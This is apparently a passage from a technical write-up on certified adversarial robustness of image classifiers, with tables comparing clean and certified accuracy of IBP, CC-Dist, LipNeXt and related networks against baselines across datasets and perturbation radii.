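| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.30%, 0.0% | CROWN-IBP: 16.23%, 8.73% | CC-Dist: 28.17%, 13.96% | 24.07 | 12.13 | 50% |

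The early networks date from 2021, except the one for downsampled ImageNet, a WideResNet from 2020. Certified accuracy rose in every row, so none of these networks gained clean accuracy by giving up certified accuracy. At 8/255, however, certified accuracy rose by only 0.55 points.

Variation between training runs hardly affects most of these shares. De Palma's averages over six runs give the same shares for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, rounded to whole percentages. The share for downsampled ImageNet is less certain. CC-Dist's average clean accuracy there is 28.62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 points either way, so the share closed could be between 48% and 55%.

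### The same calculation for robustness

There is also a gap in certified accuracy, which is the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack minus the certified network's certified accuracy. The baseline's AutoAttack accuracy is the most robustness anyone could prove for it, so the gap measures how much robustness the certified network either lacks or has but can't be proved to have.

| Setting | Baseline under AutoAttack | Early certified | Recent certified | First gap | Present gap | Share closed |
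|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 93.10% | 93.98% | 0.73 | −0.15 | all |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 52.85% | 64.60% | 20.41 | 8.66 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 34.97% | 35.52% | 6.65 | 6.10 | 8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.87% | 27.88% | 16.30 | 6.29 | 61% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 8.73% | 13.96% | 16.61 | 11.38 | 31% |

On MNIST, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than its teacher's accuracy under attack. It is about a point lower than the accuracy of a better adversarially trained CNN-7, which scores 95.02% under AutoAttack. The other gaps may be slightly too large, because a stronger attack would lower the baselines.

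At 8/255, the certified network is 6 points behind the adversarially trained network in robustness and 23 points behind in clean accuracy. Most of the lost clean accuracy is on images that the adversarially trained network labels correctly but not robustly. On TinyImageNet, the larger gap is in robustness. Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP network cuts that gap to 3.50 points, but its clean accuracy is 7.4 points below the baseline, compared with 3.4 for CC-Dist.

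### Starting from a different early network

The 2021 IBP networks are a convenient starting point because they share the CNN-7 architecture, but on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they were less accurate on clean images than the first IBP networks of 2018. The next table changes only the starting point, keeping the same baselines and recent networks. Its last two columns start from IBP with better settings, which removes the part of the gain that tuning alone can achieve with an old method.

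| Setting | Share from 2021 IBP | Earlier network | Share | IBP, retuned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 67% | IBP, 2018: 98.34%, 91.95% | 47% | 98.52%, 94.00% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69% | IBP, 2018: 70.2%, 50.0% | 63% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21% | CROWN-IBP, 2020: 46.29%, 33.38% | 28% | 52.59%, 35.09% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 84% | CROWN-IBP, 2020: 27.82%, 15.86% | 82% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 83% |
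| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 50% (from 2020) | IBP, 2018: 15.96%, 6.13% | 50% | none | none |

Measuring from 2018 lowers the share of the gap closed on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by six points. Using that year's scaled-up convex relaxation as the starting point, which had lower clean but higher certified accuracy than IBP, gives 66%, so the choice of starting point has little effect on the conclusion for this radius. On MNIST, the share falls by 20 points, but only 67 test images are at issue.

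The result at 8/255 depends most on the starting point. Starting from the 2020 network raises the share of the gap closed to 28%, and starting from retuned IBP lowers it to 10%. Retuned IBP, the oldest interval method, is only 2.5 points behind CC-Dist in clean accuracy and 0.4 points behind in certified accuracy.

The retuned IBP network for TinyImageNet comes from the 2025 grid search. The later automated search improved IBP on that dataset, so the 83% would be lower if measured from a fully tuned IBP network.

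### Stronger baselines

The share closed can also be written as

share closed = gain in clean accuracy / (baseline − first network's clean accuracy).

A more accurate baseline always lowers the share of the gap that has closed, because it widens the gap without changing the gain. On CIFAR-10, CC-Dist's gain in clean accuracy over the 2021 IBP network is 14.71 points at 2/255 and 6.19 points at 8/255.

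| Baseline for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Gaps at 2/255 | Share closed | Gaps at 8/255 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained CNN-7 | 88.23%, 78.16% | 21.4, then 6.7 | 69% | 29.2, then 23.0 | 21% |
| Undefended CNN-7 | 91.27% | 24.4, then 9.7 | 60% | 42.3, then 36.1 | 15% |
| Most robust adversarially trained model | 93.60% | none at this radius | none | 44.7, then 38.5 | 14% |
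| Best undefended model | 99.50% | 32.7, then 18.0 | 45% | 50.6, then 44.4 | 12% |

The first row has two clean accuracies because each radius has its own network. The third row's model, which leads RobustBench at 8/255, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 38 points higher than CC-Dist's, and it withstands attacks on more than twice as many images as CC-Dist can certify.

The last two rows also reflect larger architectures and more training data, so the first row is the better measure of certified training itself.

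The gap depends on the baseline, even among CNN-7 networks. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT trails its teacher by 19.86 points at 8/255, compared with 23.03 for CC-Dist. AD-CERT has 1.4 points less clean accuracy than CC-Dist, and its gap is smaller only because its teacher reaches 73.55%. Measured against Melis and colleagues' strongest CNN-7, at 78.95%, AD-CERT would trail by 25.3 points and CC-Dist by 23.8.

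On TinyImageNet, the gap also widens when the adversarially trained model has a better architecture. CC-Dist trails the adversarially trained PreActResNet18, which has 50.90% clean accuracy, by 7.1 points instead of 3.4, and the share of the gap closed falls from 84% to 71%.

The baselines have risen too. In Bunzel's figures, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models published in 2024 averaged 4.3 points more clean accuracy than those from 2018. ReLU networks certified at 8/255 gained 6.2 points between 2021 and 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but measuring the gap against a rising baseline would cancel much of that gain.

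### Other certified networks at 8/255

At 8/255, several variants of CC-Dist's teacher penalty do slightly better than CC-Dist itself on clean images. The most accurate, which De Palma calls CC-Dist₁, uses the full interval bounds in the penalty. It reaches 55.91% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, which closes 24% of the original gap.

The ℓ∞-distance network trained with a million generated images closes much more. Its clean accuracy is 62.02%, so the gap is

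78.16 − 62.02 = 16.14 points,

and the share closed is 45%. Its certified accuracy is 37.53%. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the baseline learned only from the original 50,000 training images. Against the best undefended model, the gap is still 37.5 points.

One IBP network in the automated search reached almost the same clean accuracy, 62.20%, and would also close 45% of the gap. But its certified accuracy is 28.33%, 6.6 points below that of the 2021 network at the start of the series, so most of its apparent progress comes from giving up certified accuracy.

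### ℓ2 networks

The ℓ2 table uses undefended networks as baselines because no adversarially trained version of LipNeXt exists. Its gaps therefore include the accuracy that adversarial training alone would lose, so they can't be compared with those in the first ℓ∞ table. The baselines are WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CNN-7 for TinyImageNet and the best undefended model for ImageNet. Certified accuracies are for the radius in the first column.

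| Setting | Baseline clean | Early network | Recent network | First gap | Present gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 96.00% | Cayley: 74.6%, 61.4% | LipNeXt: 85.0%, 73.2% | 21.4 | 11.0 | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, generated data | 96.00% | Cayley: 74.6%, 61.4% | LipNeXt: 92.7%, 81.7% | 21.4 | 3.3 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 80.75% | Cayley: 43.3%, 29.2% | LipNeXt: 57.4%, 44.1% | 37.5 | 23.4 | 38% |
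| CIFAR-100, 36/255, generated data | 80.75% | Cayley: 43.3%, 29.2% | LipNeXt: 63.6%, 55.2% | 37.5 | 17.2 | 54% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 47.96% | SLL: 32.1%, 23.2% | LipNeXt: 45.5%, 35.0% | 15.9 | 2.5 | 84% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 91.00% | LiResNet: 45.6%, 35.0% | LipNeXt: 57.0%, 41.2% | 45.4 | 34.0 | 25% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 91.00% | LiResNet: 18.8%, 14.2% | LipNeXt: 41.0%, 22.4% | 72.2 | 50.0 | 31% |

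The Cayley networks date from 2021, and SLL and LiResNet from 2023. In the two rows with generated data, only the more recent network used it, so those shares reflect both better methods and more data.

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has almost caught up with ordinary undefended networks. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, 2.6 points below the 95.34% median of Bunzel's architecture-matched references for RobustBench's ℓ2 track. But Bunzel chose those references to match other models. An undefended network with LipNeXt's 512 million parameters, trained on the same generated images, would probably be more accurate, which would make the true gap larger. The best undefended model reaches 99.50%, 6.8 points above LipNeXt.

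CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, and Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture on both, but LipNeXt is still 17 points behind on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the gap on CIFAR-10 has nearly closed partly because ten classes are easier to classify than a hundred. The CIFAR-10 result has not yet been replicated.

The ImageNet shares use the record holder as the baseline, which had the advantages of extra training data and an attention-based architecture. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. If the baseline is instead the median undefended model, with 82.60% accuracy, LipNeXt's gap at a radius of 36/255 falls to 25.6 points, but the share closed rises only to 31%.

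### Why the comparison at ℓ2 0.5 flatters LipNeXt

LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is also higher than the 91.79% average for the 20 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's ℓ2 track. This doesn't by itself show that certifiably robust models now give up no more clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

Those 20 models defend against perturbations of radius 0.5, which is 3.5 times LipNeXt's 36/255. Training for a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt is 16 points less accurate when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

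The clean comparison leaves out a gap in robustness at similar radii. The adversarially trained models average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at 0.42 and would be lower at 0.5. Part of that difference arises because certificates are conservative and miss some predictions that are in fact robust, so attacking LipNeXt at 0.5 would give a fairer comparison.

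LipNeXt and the 20 models also differ in training data and size. LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was trained with generated images. The 20 models date from 2019 to 2024, and the early ones lower their average. The ten most robust of them average 93.80% clean accuracy, 1.1 points more than LipNeXt. A fair baseline would be a network of LipNeXt's size, trained adversarially against perturbations of 36/255 on the same images, but nobody appears to have published one.

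### When each setting last improved

The table below dates the last clear gain. A gain is clear if a new network beats the earlier published best in either clean or certified accuracy by more than half a percentage point and loses no more than half a point in the other. The threshold comes from Kaulen and colleagues, who treat a half-point difference as a tie.

| Setting | Last clear gain in clean accuracy | Last clear gain in certified accuracy |
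|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 2018, IBP | 2019, CROWN-IBP |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2026, CC-Dist | 2024, CC-IBP |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, ReLU networks | 2026, CC-Dist | 2021, IBP |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, distance networks and SortNet | 2024, generated data | 2024, generated data |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 2026, CC-Dist | 2026, retuned MTL-IBP |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 2026, CC-Dist | 2026, CC-Dist |
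| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 2026, LipNeXt | 2026, LipNeXt |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 2026, LipNeXt | 2026, LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 2026, LipNeXt | 2025, BRONet with generated data |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | 2026, LipNeXt | 2026, LipNeXt |

Clean accuracy on MNIST rose slowly from 98.34% in 2018 to 98.85% in 2026. The half-point rule hides this rise because half a point is nearly the whole remaining gap, which also means that no future method can gain much more.

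Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is still improving but may be approaching the limit of this architecture and type of training. In 2026, CC-Dist and the retuned SABR network used different methods to reach nearly the same clean and certified accuracies, with clean accuracy about six and a half points below the baseline. It is debatable when certified accuracy stopped improving. In De Palma's repeated runs, CC-Dist certified 0.9 points more than CC-IBP, a clear difference under equal conditions. But the 2025 grid search had already reached 64.41% with MTL-IBP by giving up clean accuracy, so CC-Dist barely raised the record.

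TinyImageNet has the smallest remaining ℓ∞ gap apart from MNIST, and clean and certified accuracy both rose in 2026. Clean accuracy is now close to the limit of the CNN-7 architecture, which reaches only 47.96% without any defence. Certified networks will need a better architecture to improve much further, but larger ReLU networks have so far been hard to train with interval bounds.

On downsampled ImageNet, half the gap remains and clean accuracy is rising quickly. The latest gain in certified accuracy is small but probably real, since De Palma's averages of 14.12% with a teacher and 13.56% without one have confidence intervals that do not overlap. Researchers have tuned so little on this dataset that it has more untested room for improvement than any other ℓ∞ setting.

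CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the setting where clean accuracy has stalled far below its baseline. For ReLU networks, it has risen by about 1.2 points a year since 2021, and at that pace, closing the remaining 23-point gap would take another 19 years. The certified distance networks reached much higher clean accuracy at this radius in 2024, but no later result has improved on theirs.

The ℓ2 networks are improving on every dataset, though from very different starting points. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 has barely changed since 2025. The 34-point gap to the undefended record there is larger than any current ℓ∞ gap measured against an adversarially trained CNN-7, even though 36/255 is a tiny radius for ImageNet-sized images.
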